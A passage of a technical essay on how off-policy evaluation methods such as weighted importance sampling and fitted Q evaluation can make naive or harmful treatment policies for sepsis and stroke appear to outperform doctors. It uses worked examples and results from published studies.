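The sepsis scores reported by Luo and colleagues seem to come from very few patients. Under the ±100 survival reward, discounted by 0.99 per step, the zero-treatment and alternating policies both scored 84.29. This equals 100 × 0.99¹⁷, the return for a surviving patient with an 18-step record. The action-frequency policy scored 86.87, or 100 × 0.99¹⁴, the return for a surviving patient with a 15-step record.

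Many patients have the same return under that reward, so the match alone doesn't prove that one patient decided the score. But zero treatment and the alternating policy also tied under two rewards that change from step to step. Both scored 13.34 when the reward followed organ failure and blood lactate, and −4.58 when it followed the early-warning score NEWS2. A policy learned with batch-constrained Q-learning had the same three scores. Most likely, a single patient had nearly all the weight under all three policies. If so, the learned policy's score is mostly that patient's outcome and is little evidence about the doses the policy recommends.

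### The pull towards the recorded return

In the ten-patient example, treatment had no effect on survival. Suppose instead that patients die if they receive two or three rare actions and survive otherwise. The clinicians give that many rare actions to 2.8% of patients, so the value of their policy is 0.94. The random policy would give that many to half of patients, so its true value is 0.

A sample of ten patients has a 75% chance of containing nobody who received two or more rare actions. In that case, everyone in the sample survives, and WIS gives the random policy a score of 1.00, as it would any other policy. If the sample contains one such patient, the score is typically about −0.5. Over many samples of ten, the WIS score averages about 0.6, which is closer to the clinicians' 0.94 than to the random policy's true value of 0.

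WIS has this bias because it can only reweight outcomes that the clinicians' treatment produced. With few records, these outcomes seldom include the consequences of treatments that clinicians avoid. The random policy's score is then close to the clinicians' and can easily exceed it by chance. Plain importance sampling has no such bias and would average 0, but it would score about +0.5 in most samples and far below zero in a few.

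Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, note that this bias makes leave-one-out validation useless for choosing between policies, because it validates on one trajectory at a time and WIS gives every policy the same score on a single trajectory. WIS estimates can also be unstable with larger validation sets. When the team split 1,000 simulated sepsis patients into training and validation sets in ten ways, the estimates varied drastically with the split.

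### How many records would be enough

The sample has to be large enough to include the kinds of trajectory that the target policy would often produce. The size depends on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the target policy from the behaviour policy,

$$D=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,\ln\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the importance weight, so $D$ is the average logarithm of this weight over trajectories that the target policy would produce. It is zero if the two policies are equally likely to produce each trajectory. Logarithms turn products into sums, so $D$ tends to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

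Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate estimation generally takes about $e^D$ records, with either plain importance sampling or WIS. If $D$ grows in proportion to the length of a stay, the number of records needed grows exponentially with that length.

Fewer records aren't enough because the sample will probably miss the trajectories with the largest weights. Under the behaviour policy the weights average one, so at most a fraction $1/c$ of trajectories can have a weight above $c$. The chance that a sample of $n$ contains any of them is therefore at most $n/c$. Let $n=e^{D-t}$, where $t$ measures how far the sample falls short, and let $c=e^{D-t/2}$, so that this chance is at most $e^{-t/2}$. Suppose that patients with weights up to $c$ all survive and those with larger weights all die. If $t$ is large, WIS will almost always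 estimate survival at 100%, although many patients might die under the target policy. The deaths after two or three rare actions in the previous example follow the same pattern.

For the random policy in that example, each decision adds ½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51, to $D$. Three decisions give a $D$ of 1.53, and $e^{1.53}$ is about 5 records. Thirteen decisions, the average stay in the cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, give a $D$ of 6.64 and about 770 records.

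For the sepsis problem, Luo and colleagues print how often each of the 25 actions occurs in their training data. The commonest accounts for 13.9% of steps and the rarest for 0.14%. Suppose that clinicians chose doses at these rates and ignored the patient's state. The divergence of the random policy at one step would be

$$\sum_{a=1}^{25}\frac{1}{25}\ln\frac{1/25}{p_a}\approx 0.65.$$

Over 13 steps this adds up to 8.4, which implies about 4,500 trajectories. Over 18 steps, the length of the record behind the score of 84.29, it implies about 115,000. According to Nie and colleagues, this widely used sepsis dataset has about 14,000 patients. A 15% test set, the share Luo and colleagues used, would contain about 2,100.

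The 4,500 is only a rough guide. Clinicians do respond to the patient's state, which makes their dose probabilities more uneven within each state and usually raises the requirement. The threshold is also not sharp. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the exact bounds, in which the error depends on how much the log weights vary around their average. Here their standard deviation over 13 steps is about 5, and $e^5$ is about 150, so the practical requirement could be more than a hundred times smaller or larger.

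A criterion based on the variance of the weights would be much stricter. With the same frequencies, the average squared weight is 5.55 for one step and about 5 billion for 13, so roughly 5 billion trajectories would be needed before the variance became tolerable. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the gap to rare, very large weights, which dominate the variance but have less influence after taking logarithms. The requirement based on $D$ never exceeds the one based on variance and can be far lower, as it is here. Even so, the test set has less than half of the 4,500 records needed under the criterion based on $D$.

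### Why plain importance sampling can reward a policy that matches nobody

Plain importance sampling has another fault, which depends on the sign of the rewards. If every return is negative, the highest possible score is zero, and a policy gets that score by giving every patient a weight of zero.

Suppose the ten patients' returns are −3 for survivors and −5 for those who died, perhaps because time in hospital lowers the return. The clinicians score −3.4. A policy that would never have chosen any of the recorded treatments scores 0, so it ranks above them. Adding 5 to every return cannot change which policy is better for patients, but it raises the clinicians' score to 1.6. The other policy still scores 0 and now ranks below them.

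Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, found that learning algorithms exploit this fault, and called the result *propensity overfitting*. A propensity is the logged probability of the recorded action. They studied single decisions, such as which advertisement to show, and measured losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In their worked example, a system receives one of $k$ inputs and picks one of $k$ answers at random. A correct answer has a loss of −2 and a wrong one a loss of −1. If no input appears twice, a rule can repeat every logged answer, right or wrong. Each record then has a weight of $k$, so with 1,000 possible answers the estimated loss is −1,000 or lower, though the lowest possible true loss is −2. If 2 is added to every loss, a rule that avoids all the logged answers has an estimated loss of zero, the same as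 a perfect rule.

Swaminathan and Joachims also saw this in training. On a dataset with 22 possible labels for each item, they trained the same algorithm with the losses shifted to be all positive or all negative. With positive losses, the algorithm learned a policy whose average weight on the logged data was 0.000. It got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong on test items, worse than guessing, while the policy that had produced the logs got 3.4 wrong. With negative losses, the average weight was 2.8 and the error was 2.2 labels. When they replaced the estimator with WIS, which they call self-normalised, the average weight was 0.94 and the error about 2.1 labels with either shift.

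WIS avoids the fault because adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to every policy's score, but this protection depends on overlap. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) shows that if a policy puts probability on actions that the records can't contain, its weights no longer average one. A learning algorithm can then raise even a self-normalised score by moving the policy away from the recorded data.

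A naive policy isn't trained, so it can't overfit, but the fault in plain importance sampling can still raise its score. Under the NEWS2 reward, patients lose points at every step according to how abnormal their vital signs are, and lose one more point if they die. The doctors' recorded return was −4.39. A constant policy that matched the recorded treatment of hardly any patients would score close to zero under plain importance sampling, more than four points better than the doctors. Luo and colleagues used WIS, so this fault doesn't explain the naive policies' wins in their study.

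### Choosing the worse policy more than half the time

When an analyst compares two policies, how often the estimator ranks them correctly matters more than its average error. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill) calls a selection method *fair* if it is at least as likely to choose the best policy as any other. With two policies, that means choosing the better one at least half the time. The paper shows that importance sampling can be unfair even when both policies are equally far from the behaviour policy.

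In their example, an agent moves along a chain of ten positions for 200 steps. Moving left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the agent reaches the last position, where each further move right earns 10. A short-sighted policy goes left 99% of the time and is worth about 198. A far-sighted policy goes right 99% of the time and is worth about 1,700. The behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability.

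With 1,000 recorded trajectories, plain importance sampling gave the short-sighted policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and WIS did so about 95% of the time. The records with the largest weights show why. For the far-sighted policy, that is the record with the most moves right, typically about 123 out of 200. The 77 or so moves left earn 1 each, but they keep sending the agent back to the start, so it seldom collects the reward of 10. For the short-sighted policy, the top record has about 123 moves left and earns at least 123. WIS therefore compares about 123 with a return that is usually below 100. Doroudi and colleagues note that fitting a model to the data, or just glancing at it, would easily reveal that going right earns more.

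Their second example shows that WIS can favour policies that do well on short trajectories. Half the trajectories last 2 steps and half last 80, and the behaviour policy again chooses between two actions at random. One policy does well only on the short trajectories and scores 1.39 when run directly. The other does well only on the long ones and scores 39.52. The median WIS estimates were 1.98 and 0.02, which reversed the ranking. A long trajectory matches either policy at only about half its steps, which reduces its weight to almost nothing. Both estimates therefore come from the short trajectories alone. Hospital stays also vary in length, so analysts can't assume that long-stay patients count for much in a WIS score.

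Plain importance sampling is unbiased, but these reversals can still happen. A policy's estimate can be too low in most samples and far too high in a few, and still be right on average. The analyst has only one sample, which is probably one of those where the estimate is too low.

### Truncation and bootstrapping

*Truncation* limits the largest weights before computing the WIS score. Luo and colleagues set the limit at 1. In the ten-patient example, this reduces the three largest weights to 1 and raises the ESS from 1.67 to 5.5. The random policy's two scores change from 0.96 to 0.84 and from −0.55 to 0.44. It now beats the clinicians in 21 of the 45 cases instead of 36.

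The truncated score is steadier, but it is no longer an estimate of the random policy's value. With a limit of 1, each trajectory counts in proportion to

$$p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\min\!\left(\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)},\,1\right)=\min\big(p_{\pi_b}(\tau),\,p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\big),$$

so a treatment course counts for little if either policy would rarely produce it. Half of the random policy's patients would receive two or more rare actions, but such patients make up only 7% of the truncated estimate. If those patients always die, the truncated score would approach 0.86 with unlimited data, although the true value is 0. Truncation makes the bias towards the clinicians' value permanent. In plain importance sampling, Swaminathan and Joachims add, limiting the weights only makes the fault with the sign of the rewards worse.

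*Bootstrapping* draws a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, and computes the WIS score again. Luo and colleagues did this 100 times and averaged the results. The patient with the largest weight appears in about 63% of the samples. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each patient's weight is far greater than those of all lower-ranked patients together. The top patient's outcome then makes up about 63% of the average score, the second patient's 23% and the third's 9%, so the estimate depends mostly on about two patients instead of one. With 85% survival, a useless policy would still score higher than the clinicians 72% of the time. The spread of the 100 scores would show that the estimate is unstable, but averaging them hides it.

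Luo and colleagues tried both remedies on the sepsis data. Under the survival reward, the recorded return was 61.54, and the naive policies scored as follows:

| Policy | WIS | Bootstrapped | Truncated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero treatment | 84.29 | 84.05 | 84.29 | 84.23 |
| Alternating | 84.29 | 81.21 | 84.29 | 79.85 |
| Random | 86.80 | 84.35 | 86.64 | 80.84 |
| Action-frequency | 86.87 | 54.60 | 86.87 | 66.22 |
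| Maximum treatment | −89.05 | −75.94 | −89.05 | −79.75 |

Truncation alone left four of the five scores unchanged to two decimals. Probably either no patient's weight exceeded 1, or the top patient still outweighed everyone else after truncation. WIS depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so limiting their absolute size may not change the score. If the two largest weights are 0.01 and 0.0001, the first patient has 99% of their combined weight, and a limit of 1 changes neither weight.

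Bootstrapping lowered the action-frequency policy's score from 86.87 to 54.60, below the doctors' score. A drop that large suggests that the most heavily weighted patient survived and at least one of the next few died. Adding truncation raised the policy's score above the doctors' again. With both remedies, four of the five naive policies still beat the recorded return. The same four also beat it under the organ-failure reward, scoring between 11.49 and 13.34 against a recorded return of 9.47.

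Under the NEWS2 reward, the two remedies together erased the naive policies' lead over the doctors. Random dosing had scored −3.84 and the action-frequency policy −3.78, both better than the doctors' −4.39. With both remedies, each scored −4.50. Most of the change came from bootstrapping, since truncation alone left both policies ahead of the doctors. The choice of reward probably helped too. Under the survival reward, nearly every survivor's return is above average, so almost any surviving patient with enough weight can put a policy ahead of the doctors. NEWS2 returns differ among survivors, so a policy whose score depends on two or three of them doesn't automatically get this advantage.

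## How a bad policy can gain from patient selection, bias and misjudged probabilities

With enough records, an estimate no longer depends on the luck of two or three patients. But more records don't correct the error if the patients who would show that a policy is harmful are missing from the data, or if the behaviour model gives the wrong probabilities for doctors' treatment choices. A bad policy can then appear to beat the doctors by a margin that looks more certain as the dataset grows.

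### Never treating anyone

Gottesman and colleagues found an example in their own sepsis data. They learned a policy from 80% of their 19,275 patients and estimated its value on the other 20%, repeating this for 50 random splits. They also evaluated the physicians' policy, random dosing and a policy of never giving either drug. Under a weighted per-decision estimator, the no-drug policy appeared best.

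Only patients who received neither drug during their stay count towards the no-treatment policy's score. They were less ill to begin with, but the estimator attributes their low mortality to the policy.

A weighted doubly robust (DR) estimator ranked the policies differently on the same records, putting the learned policy above the physicians with a fairly narrow spread across the splits. The scores for random dosing and no treatment varied much more and often fell well below the physicians' score. Gottesman and colleagues warn that the disease model inside this estimator is optimistic, which makes the estimator's scores optimistic too. The learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared under the estimator without a model.

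They then counted how many patients each estimate used. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. Even a policy that always took the physicians' most common action matched only 167 patients, who stayed for six steps. These counts include every patient with a non-zero weight, however small, so the effective sample size (ESS) may be lower.

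The matching patients have short stays because the policy must agree with the doctor at every step. If it agrees half the time, a patient with three steps has a one in eight chance of matching throughout, and a patient with 13 steps has a one in 8,192 chance. The score therefore mostly reflects patients who left intensive care quickly, whether they recovered or died.

Doroudi and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, *per-horizon* weighted importance sampling. It computes a separate WIS estimate for each length of trajectory and then averages the estimates, for example according to how common each length is in the records:

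$$\hat V_{\text{PHWIS}}=\sum_{l}\frac{n_l}{n}\,\hat V_{\text{WIS},\,l}.$$

In the example with short and long trajectories, ordinary WIS chose the worse policy more often than not when the long trajectories had 20 steps. The per-horizon version always chose the policy that did better in direct trials. But it needs some matching patients at every length, and 25 patients spread over stays of up to 20 steps leave many lengths with one patient or none. It also doesn't correct for differences in severity between patients with equally long stays.

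### Why the weights don't always correct for severity

Importance weighting is meant to correct for this kind of selection. If doctors rarely leave very ill patients untreated, the few untreated ones should get large weights so that they represent the rest. A made-up example with a single decision shows when this works.

Suppose 70% of patients are mildly ill and 30% severely ill. Doctors leave half of the mildly ill untreated, and 95% of the mildly ill survive either way. Of the severely ill, 60% survive with treatment and 10% without. Between 84% and 85% of patients survive under the doctors, and 69.5% would survive if nobody received treatment. With unlimited records, WIS gives these estimates for never treating:

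| Share of severely ill patients left untreated | Severity recorded? | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | 69.5% |
| 2% | No | 93.6% |
| None | Yes | 95.0% |

In the top row, an untreated patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 if mildly ill and 1/0.02 = 50 if severely ill. These weights restore the original mix of patients, so the estimate is correct. If the records omit severity, every untreated patient gets the same weight, and the estimate mostly describes the mildly ill. If doctors treat all severely ill patients, there are no untreated ones to weight, so weighting cannot estimate what would have happened to them without treatment.

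In practice, the situation in the top row can easily become the one in the bottom row. A sample of 100 patients has a 55% chance of containing no severely ill patient who went untreated, and the estimate is then typically about 95%. If a severely ill patient has an independent 2% chance of going untreated at each of three decisions, only eight in a million such patients will go untreated at all three.

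The zero-treatment policy exposes the fault in both of the lower rows because its estimated survival is far above the doctors' rate. A policy of treating everyone would not, because when severity is missing from the records, its estimated survival is 79.0%, below the doctors' rate. That looks like the expected result, but in the example, treating everyone is slightly better than what the doctors do.

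Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, consider a policy that withholds treatment only from critically ill patients. Doctors rarely do this, so these patients' weights tend towards zero. The estimate then leaves out most deaths, which gives the policy a misleadingly high score.

Learning algorithms can make the same mistake. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With no examples of what happened without treatment, the algorithm estimated that an untried option might be better. An estimator that favours undertreating the sickest patients would also favour the learned policy, so the zero-treatment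 policy is a particularly relevant baseline.

### Mortality plotted against distance from the recommended dose

In place of an off-policy estimate, some studies have used a simpler check, a plot of patients' mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommended and the dose the doctor gave. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, the plot has a U shape, which seems to show that patients do best when doctors happen to give the dose the policy recommended.

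Gottesman and colleagues found this shape when they plotted their learned policy for both fluids and vasopressors. They found the same shape for random dosing and for no treatment. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three policies' results apart.

In the no-treatment plot, the recommended dose is always zero, so the distance from it is the dose the patient received. Mortality rises with this distance because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The other plots look similar because of how the researchers divided doses into levels. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the lower three of the four non-zero levels all lie close to zero.

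Suppose the four levels correspond to doses of 1, 2, 4 and 30 units. A patient who received 30 units is then at least 26 units away from any lower recommendation. Most patients' horizontal position therefore depends on the dose they received and hardly at all on the policy. Levels of equal width would reduce this problem but would put nearly all patients in the lowest few levels, leaving little data on the most severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots altogether.

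Naive policies work very well as a check here. If a plot supports random dosing as well as it supports the learned policy, it can't be evidence for the learned policy, even if the true value of random dosing is unknown.

### Errors in small probabilities

The behaviour probability is the denominator of each ratio, so an error of a given size changes the ratio more when the true probability is small. If the behaviour model's estimate is one percentage point too low, the ratio is 2% too high for a dose that doctors give half the time, but twice what it should be for a dose they give 2% of the time.

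Another made-up example shows how such an error can favour a bad policy. Half of the patients are mildly ill, with a survival rate of 95%, and half are severely ill, with a survival rate of 65%. Treatment makes no difference, so the true survival rate is 80% under any policy. Doctors choose between a common dose and a rare one, which they give 10% of the time to both groups. The behaviour model is correct for the severely ill but puts the rare dose at only 2% for the mildly ill. With unlimited records, WIS gives these survival rates:

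| Target policy | One decision | Three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted behaviour model | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Accurate copy of the doctors | 82.1% | 86.0% |
| Random choice between the two doses | 87.4% | 93.9% |
| Always the common dose | 79.4% | 78.1% |

A mildly ill patient who received the rare dose should have a weight of 5 under the random policy after one decision, but the error raises it to 25. Mildly ill patients therefore get too much weight in the average. With three decisions the error compounds, and the random policy appears to save about 14 more patients per hundred than the doctors.

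Scoring the fitted behaviour model can't reveal the error, because its ratios are all one. With an accurate copy of the behaviour policy, the error shows up as a score other than the expected 80%. But a copy that gave the rare dose a 2% probability for the mildly ill as well would score exactly 80%, and a second model trained by the same method on the same patients may well share the first one's mistakes.

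The random policy exposes the error only because the error concerns the healthier patients. If the model had instead underestimated the probability of the rare dose for severely ill patients, the random policy would have scored 72.6% after one decision. An analyst would see random dosing score below the doctors, as expected, and might conclude that the estimator was sound.

### How well behaviour models fit real doctors

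Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured how much these errors matter. They began with a simulated agent that takes 15 steps around a map, choosing among five actions. They knew the agent's true action probabilities and varied the behaviour model's accuracy by changing its settings and training data. When the estimated probability of the recorded action was off by 0.06 on average, the WIS estimate could differ by more than 50% from the one computed with the true probabilities.

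They then compared behaviour models on the sepsis problem with 25 doses. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often doctors choose each action. A model can predict the most likely dose well and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving that dose a probability of 95% when doctors choose it 70% of the time. They measured calibration by total variation distance, the share of probability that must move between doses to make two distributions identical.

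| Behaviour model | Organ-failure score 0–4 | Score 5–9 | Score 10–13 | Score 14–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| Random forest | 0.214 | 0.254 | 0.309 | 0.337 |
| Logistic regression | 0.249 | 0.269 | 0.309 | 0.356 |
| Neural network | 0.213 | 0.246 | 0.399 | 0.426 |

All four models performed worse for patients with severe organ failure than for the least ill, and the neural network's performance dropped the most. There are fewer severely ill patients to learn from, and they account for many of the deaths.

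The comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour model over the other three. Nobody knows the doctors' true probabilities, so Raghu and colleagues used the doses given to the most similar patients in a held-out set as the standard. A nearest-neighbour model makes its estimates in much the same way.

Their other test doesn't have this problem. They divided the patients into two parts and treated the doctors' habits in one part as the target policy. The average return in that part was the right answer, which they tried to estimate from the other part. In one version, they split the patients at random. In the other, one part contained half of the patients who never received vasopressors, and the second contained everyone else.

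| Estimator and split | Squared error, nearest neighbours | Squared error, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Per-horizon WIS, random split | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Per-horizon WIS, vasopressor split | 2.04 | 4.65 |
| Per-horizon weighted DR, random split | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| Per-horizon weighted DR, vasopressor split | 3.90 | 3.90 |

The nearest-neighbour model was clearly better under per-horizon WIS, but the choice of model made almost no difference under the DR estimator. Raghu and colleagues explain that the DR estimator's outcome model dominated the estimate, so the weights had little influence. The similar results therefore don't show that the estimator had corrected the neural network's probabilities. Used alone, the outcome model had an error of 0.177 on the random split, where the target policy was nearly the same as the recorded practice, and 3.87 on the vasopressor split, where the two differed.

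The random split is close to a test with a cloned policy, because its target policy is a model of the same doctors' habits. An analyst can run it on one hospital's data without a simulator. It would catch many faults in the behaviour model. But good results wouldn't show that the estimator can evaluate a policy that differs much from current practice, as the outcome model's two errors illustrate.

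### When estimated probabilities are better than true ones

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the behaviour policy's probabilities from the same records used for evaluation often gives a smaller error than using the true probabilities.

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses with equal probability between an action that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0. By chance, six of ten records contain the better action. A target policy that also chooses between them equally often has a value of 0.5, but importance sampling with the true probabilities gives 0.6. If the observed frequency of 0.6 is used as the estimated probability in the denominator, each record of the better action has a weight of 0.5/0.6, and the estimate is exactly 0.5. The estimated probability corrects for the better action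 being overrepresented in the records.

Hanna and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the family of models includes the real behaviour policy. They tested the method in small simulated worlds and on simulated robots. Hospital data are less favourable, because nobody knows which family of models includes the policy doctors follow. Hanna and colleagues also warn that a very flexible model can overfit the records and make the estimate unstable.

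In the extreme case of overfitting, the behaviour model memorises the records and gives every recorded dose a probability close to one. The weight that a naive random policy gives a patient with $T$ steps is then about $0.04^T$. A patient who stayed for three steps counts about 95 trillion times as much as one who stayed for 13, so the score is the average outcome of the patients with the shortest stays. If most of them survived, random dosing will score higher than the doctors.

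One safeguard, which Hanna and colleagues recommend, is to choose the behaviour model by how well it predicts actions in separate data. But their experiments suggest that the model that predicts actions best doesn't always produce the most accurate value estimate.

### Treatment withdrawn from dying patients

When severity isn't recorded, treatment looks harmful because doctors give more of it to patients who are likely to die. Decisions to stop treating dying patients can make treatment look helpful instead. When a patient's family and doctors agree to move to comfort care, the doctors stop vasopressors and the patient usually dies soon afterwards. If the decision isn't recorded, stopping the drugs appears to have caused the death.

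Nanayakkara and colleagues saw a pattern that fits this explanation. For patients who died, the learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors in the hours near death. Doctors gave the drugs only about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours. The team noted that families often decide to end extraordinary measures, but the training data didn't include those decisions.

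Suppose that, of 100 patients in the same recorded state, 20 are in comfort care, receive no drug and die. The other 80 receive the drug and 64 of them survive, so the doctors' survival rate is 64%. An estimator that uses only the recorded state would put survival at 80% if everyone were treated and at zero if nobody were. Treating everyone would actually save only the same 64 patients. The result for the maximum-treatment policy therefore reveals the estimator's fault, but the result for the zero-treatment policy makes the estimator appear to work.

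If the data also omit some of the severity that leads doctors to treat, the two biases push the zero-treatment score in opposite directions. They may partly cancel, so a believable score doesn't rule out either bias.

A policy that copies the doctors passes the check here but would be dangerous to use. Doctors leave 20% of patients in this state untreated, and the copy's inputs don't show which patients are in comfort care, so it would also leave 20% of the other 80 untreated. If one in five of those 16 survives without the drug, about 54 patients survive under the copy instead of 64. Its estimated score is still 64%, because its probabilities match the recorded ones exactly.

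In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) looked for this problem in a neural network trained to predict doctors' doses. They compared it with their own model, which doesn't see earlier doses and gives less weight to commonly recorded actions. The imitating network predicted doses much more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742, and scored slightly higher under fitted Q evaluation (FQE), 65.29 against 63.43.

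They then changed the patients' blood lactate and kept all other measurements the same. Lactate rises when tissues don't get enough oxygen, and doctors following treatment guidelines use it to decide when to intensify care. As lactate rose to moderate and high levels, the imitating network reduced its overall treatment intensity by about 15%, although the intensity partly recovered at the highest levels. The other model increased its treatment by about 10%.

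Ren and Liao conclude that the imitating network learned to withdraw treatment from patients who resemble the dying. This is plausible but unproven, because their data had no labels for comfort care. Patients with very high lactate and otherwise unchanged measurements may also be rare, so both networks may have been extrapolating. Still, the accuracy and FQE scores did not reveal the difference between the networks.

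### Baseline prognosis in the reward

FQE avoids the errors that come from small denominators, but differences between patients can still appear in its estimates as effects of treatment. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examined this using 44,894 patients in a Korean stroke registry who were treated since 2018. Doctors chose among six drug combinations for preventing blood clots, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

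Importance sampling was unusable even with only two decisions. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was close to 10¹⁵. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q evaluation (FQE). The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee divided this score by six.

With this reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first days, the apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). That is only about 0.06 of a point on the original disability scale, but an analyst could easily have reported it as a highly significant improvement.

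Rhee then trained a model to predict disability from 743 baseline measurements, leaving out treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation in disability. Rhee replaced each patient's disability in the reward with the difference between the actual and predicted level, and did the same for early deterioration. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). In 35,744 patients with a one-year follow-up, the same adjustment to the disability score reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

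Rhee's explanation is that the reward mostly measured how ill patients were when they arrived, and that the policy got credit for it. This can't be the full explanation. Let $f(x_0)$ be a prediction based only on the patient's condition at baseline. Every policy starts with the same patients, so subtracting the prediction lowers every policy's value by the same amount:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_e}[G-f(x_0)]-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[G-f(x_0)]=\mathbb E_{\pi_e}[G]-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[G].$$

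For a fixed policy, the true gain is therefore the same before and after the adjustment. If the estimated gain changes, at least one of the estimates was wrong.

The most likely fault is that FQE had not fully adjusted for baseline severity. Its model used 421 measurements, while the prediction used 743, and even a recorded measurement can bias the result if the regression fits it poorly. A separate comparison of patients with and without a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, offers weak support for this explanation. It involved no learned policy, yet the same adjustment reduced the estimated benefit from 0.0355 to 0.0088. The support is weak because another table in the paper puts the unadjusted benefit for the same patients at about 0.001 on this scale.

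Part of the drop may have other causes. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the one trained on adjusted three-month disability had an ESS of 2.5% of patients instead of 0.21%, which suggests it was closer to the doctors' practice. The adjusted three-month reward also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The one-year comparison avoids this second difference because its unadjusted reward had neither term, and the gain still disappeared.

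A standard sensitivity analysis had not revealed the problem. The *E-value* measures how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, which would normally suggest a very robust finding. But the calculation divides the gain by its standard error, so a precise estimate gets a high E-value even if the gain is tiny. It also doesn't account for recorded causes that the regression handled badly.

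Behaviour cloning showed no gain in this study, but that doesn't show that a clone can detect the fault. The clone scored −0.0014 (95% interval −0.0120 to +0.0091) in an early comparison of algorithms on a different reward, where the main learning algorithm showed no clear gain either (+0.0021). Rhee never scored the clone on the reward that produced the gain of 0.0101. On that reward, a faithful clone would probably have scored close to the doctors, because it recommends each treatment to much the same patients as they do.

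A rule that gives everyone the same treatment would be a better test. Among patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), those who received anticoagulants had had more severe strokes (average severity score 6.8) than those who didn't (4.2). If FQE doesn't fully adjust for this, anticoagulants will look harmful, and a rule that gives everyone the most common treatment, two antiplatelet drugs, will score higher because it avoids them. Guidelines recommend anticoagulants for most patients with atrial fibrillation, so if that rule won, it would be a strong sign of bias. Rhee did not report a score for such a rule.

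## The sepsis study in which naive policies outscored doctors

Sepsis researchers knew by 2020 that a policy of never giving drugs could get a high estimated value. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), a paper on involving clinicians in the design of such studies, mentions several cases of this and points out that researchers use the same evaluation methods to justify learned policies. In a 2024 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Luo and colleagues argued that studies of learned treatment policies should always test for this problem explicitly by scoring naive policies too.

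### Ten policies and 17,550 evaluations

Luo and colleagues used the Boston records from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They divided each record into 4-hour steps, at most 18 per record, with 25 possible doses at each step. They compared five naive policies (random, zero treatment, maximum treatment, alternating and action-frequency), a cloned policy and four policies learned by reinforcement learning. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of every dose and picks the one with the highest estimated value, even if doctors rarely gave it. The other three algorithms are less likely to choose such doses. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers their estimated values, implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns only from recorded doses, and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) excludes doses that doctors were unlikely to give.

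Five of the nine metrics estimate a policy's value: weighted importance sampling (WIS), bootstrapped WIS, truncated WIS, WIS with both changes, and a doubly robust (DR) estimate. The other four measure how closely the policy's doses match the doctors'. The team applied all nine to the whole test set and to 12 subgroups, defined by how fast and how steadily patients' early-warning scores changed. With three rewards and five random seeds, this makes 10 × 9 × 13 × 3 × 5 = 17,550 evaluations.

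That number overstates how much independent evidence there is. Half of the evaluations are of naive policies, which need no training and so hardly change with the seed. The four versions of WIS also use the same weights, so they tend to fail together.

Luo and colleagues write that if a naive policy scores above the doctors' recorded return, "it suggests that the OPE method may not be reliable". They also use the naive policies' scores as a minimum that a learned policy should exceed.

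### Scores under the early-warning reward

The main table uses the reward based on the early-warning score NEWS2. All returns under this reward are negative, and higher returns are better. F1 measures agreement with the doctors' doses on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | WIS | WIS, bootstrapped and truncated | DR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-frequency | −3.78 | −4.50 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −3.87 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
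| Random | −3.84 | −4.50 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −4.38 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Clone | −4.22 | −4.68 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
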